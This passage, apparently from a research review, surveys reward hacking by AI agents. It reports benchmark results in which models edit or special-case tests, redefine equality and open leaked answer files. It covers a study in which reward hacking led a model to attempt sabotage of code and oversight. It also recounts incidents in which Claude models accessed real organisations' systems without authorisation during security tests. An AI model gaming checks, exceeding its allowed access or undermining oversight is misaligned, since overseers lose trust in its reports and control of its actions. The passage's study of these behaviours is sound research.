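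The models may have learned similar exploits from the many coding and maths problems in their training, or they may have picked up a general style of reasoning that makes exploits easier to find. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues couldn't tell which. Part of the increase reflects ability, since some of the earlier models struggled to make progress in the more complicated settings. The later training also introduced new rewards, whereas the comparison of GRPO with evolution strategies used the same reward for both methods. The increase therefore combines the effects of the new rewards and the search process used to optimise them.

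More reasoning at the time of use had a smaller effect. All six commercial models in this test gamed their tasks more often with high reasoning effort than with low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming. Two Claude models, made by Anthropic, had their highest or joint-highest rate of gaming with no reasoning.

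### Instructions, access and difficulty

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* groups exploits by what they act on: surface features of an answer, shortcuts in the reasoning, the scorer, or parts of the environment such as tests and logs. Coding agents can exploit the environment because they often have access to the tests used to score them.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 often gamed the scoring on research engineering tasks. In one task, the model had to speed up a script that trains a neural network while producing nearly the same final weights. A model can score well by copying finished weights instead of training the network, and METR found that o3 cheated in almost every run. Results on other tasks were very different, so this isn't a general rate of cheating.

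*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures cheating without requiring anyone to judge each solution. It alters the tests for existing coding problems so that they contradict the written instructions. Agents are told to follow the instructions, so any agent that passes the tests has cheated. In the version where a single test expects the wrong output, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of problems from SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software projects, but on only 2.9% of those from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems.

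A second version adds a test that contradicts an existing one. The table shows how cheating on these problems varied with the agent's circumstances.

| Change | Agent and problems | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | GPT-5, LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | Claude Opus 4.1, SWE-bench | 55% | 50% |
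| Option to stop and ask for human help | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for human help | o3, SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |
| Several attempts with feedback instead of one | Average of all models, SWE-bench | 33% | 38% |

Under the strictest instructions, the agent was supposed to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. Under the loosest, it was supposed to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which is impossible, so some agents may have given the tests priority. But ambiguity can't explain all of the cheating, because GPT-5 and o3 also cheated in over 85% of cases when they were instructed only to implement the specification and leave the tests alone.

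Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero but also made agents worse at the original, solvable problems. Letting agents read the tests but not change them preserved their performance on those problems and was particularly effective against Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests. Read-only access did less to stop the OpenAI models, which used a wider range of methods. Some of these didn't require changing a test file, such as writing code that recognised a test and returned the expected answer, or redefining what it means for two values to be equal.

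In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) tested whether agents would open leaked answers. They used 89 computing tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, and added a folder to each containing its solution and tests. Software recorded whether the agent opened these files. They ran five agents on every task, either with no warning or with one of four increasingly specific warnings.

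GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI, opened the files in 34.5% of runs with no warning. The rate fell to 15.9% with a general warning against unintended solutions, and to 5.7% with one that mentioned an information leak. It was zero with an instruction not to open solutions or tests, and also with an instruction not to read the folder. Three other agents showed a similar decline, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. It opened the files in 47.7% of runs with no warning, 59.8% with the general warning, and 16.3% even when told not to read the folder.

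The general warning is probably the most realistic, since designers rarely know in advance which exploit to forbid. The specific instructions show what happens when they do know. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found that naming the exploit brought gaming close to zero in the sales task but had a smaller effect on coding with faulty tests.

Roth and colleagues found that agents hacked more often on harder tasks, judging difficulty by how long the agents took. In the runs with a general warning, half of the first hacks came in the first quarter of the run. This suggests that opening the files was often not a last resort, perhaps because agents explore the available files before they start work. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, however, repeated failure and feedback increased cheating. When agents hack may therefore depend on whether they can easily find an exploit or have to construct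 one.

The measure misses any exploit that doesn't involve the planted files, so it gives a lower limit on all hacking. But it also counts some behaviour that a user might accept. In one run with no warning, for example, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its report and offered to redo the task without them.

Other benchmarks rank the same agents differently. Roth and colleagues also ran four of their five agents on two benchmarks called ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie. The agents cheated on between 78% and 100% of the impossible tasks in ImpossibleBench, but none cheated on more than 2% of the tasks in EvilGenie. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, hacked most often of the four when Roth and colleagues planted answers but least often on ImpossibleBench. In another 2026 benchmark, cited in *BAITBENCH* (2026), agents manipulated the evaluator in about half of the episodes.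 An agent's rate of reward hacking therefore means little without a description of the task, the instructions and the available exploits.

### The wording of the training prompt

Learning to hack rewards in training can also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to hack rewards, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to hack the tasks and became more broadly misaligned, including attempting to sabotage code and oversight.

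They also tried presenting the same hack as acceptable in the training prompt, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still learned to hack, but the misbehaviour spread much less. The exploit satisfied the reward in both cases, so the side effects also depended on the context in which the model learned to use it.

A plausible explanation is that a model trained to cheat against instructions learns something general about breaking rules, whereas a model trained to use a permitted shortcut doesn't. But misbehaviour may persist even when ordinary tests don't reveal it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment so that it appears only when something in the context triggers it. If the training prompt acted as such a trigger, a test without similar wording would miss the problem.

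Even without a special prompt, learning to hack doesn't always make a model broadly misaligned. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned some context-dependent hacks through reinforcement learning and occasionally found new ones in unfamiliar environments, but did not become broadly misaligned. MacDiarmid and colleagues had first trained their model on documents about hacking, which may explain part of the difference, but the models and tasks may also matter.

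### A security test without a boundary

Some side effects occur because the feasible set is larger than the designer thinks. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test asked a model to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. A configuration error had left the internet connection open, although the prompts said that the model had no internet access. The prompts also didn't say which systems were part of the exercise.

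Inside a closed network, the same objective could have harmed only simulated machines. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have occurred if the tests had been isolated as intended, but the models' behaviour also mattered. One model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Another stopped as soon as it realised the systems were real, although it usually continued when Anthropic reran parts of the episode. A third, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated despite strong evidence that they weren't.

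Anthropic tested the effect of the missing boundary by replaying parts of the Mythos 5 run with a reminder to deal only with the systems named in the task. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. When the reminder came immediately before its next action, it stopped in 90% of replays. This rate fell quickly as the model continued with its plan, to 55% when one of its own turns came between the reminder and the next action, and to 40% when three did.

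Evidence about the environment affected Mythos 5's behaviour less than an explicit rule did. When Anthropic added signs that the systems were real, the model more often acknowledged that they might be, but its actions did not change significantly. Stating directly that a connection led to the public internet stopped the model from taking the harmful action by its original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

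The result also varied between models in the same scenario. In a simulated reconstruction, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about what the figures imply for real systems.

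The incidents are a selected sample. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from tests and training and found no other case as severe, but most of those transcripts didn't combine an attack task with an open connection. Dividing the four incidents by 481 million would greatly understate the risk of running such a test without a boundary. The simulated rates overstate that risk, because Anthropic built the reconstruction around a failure that had already happened.
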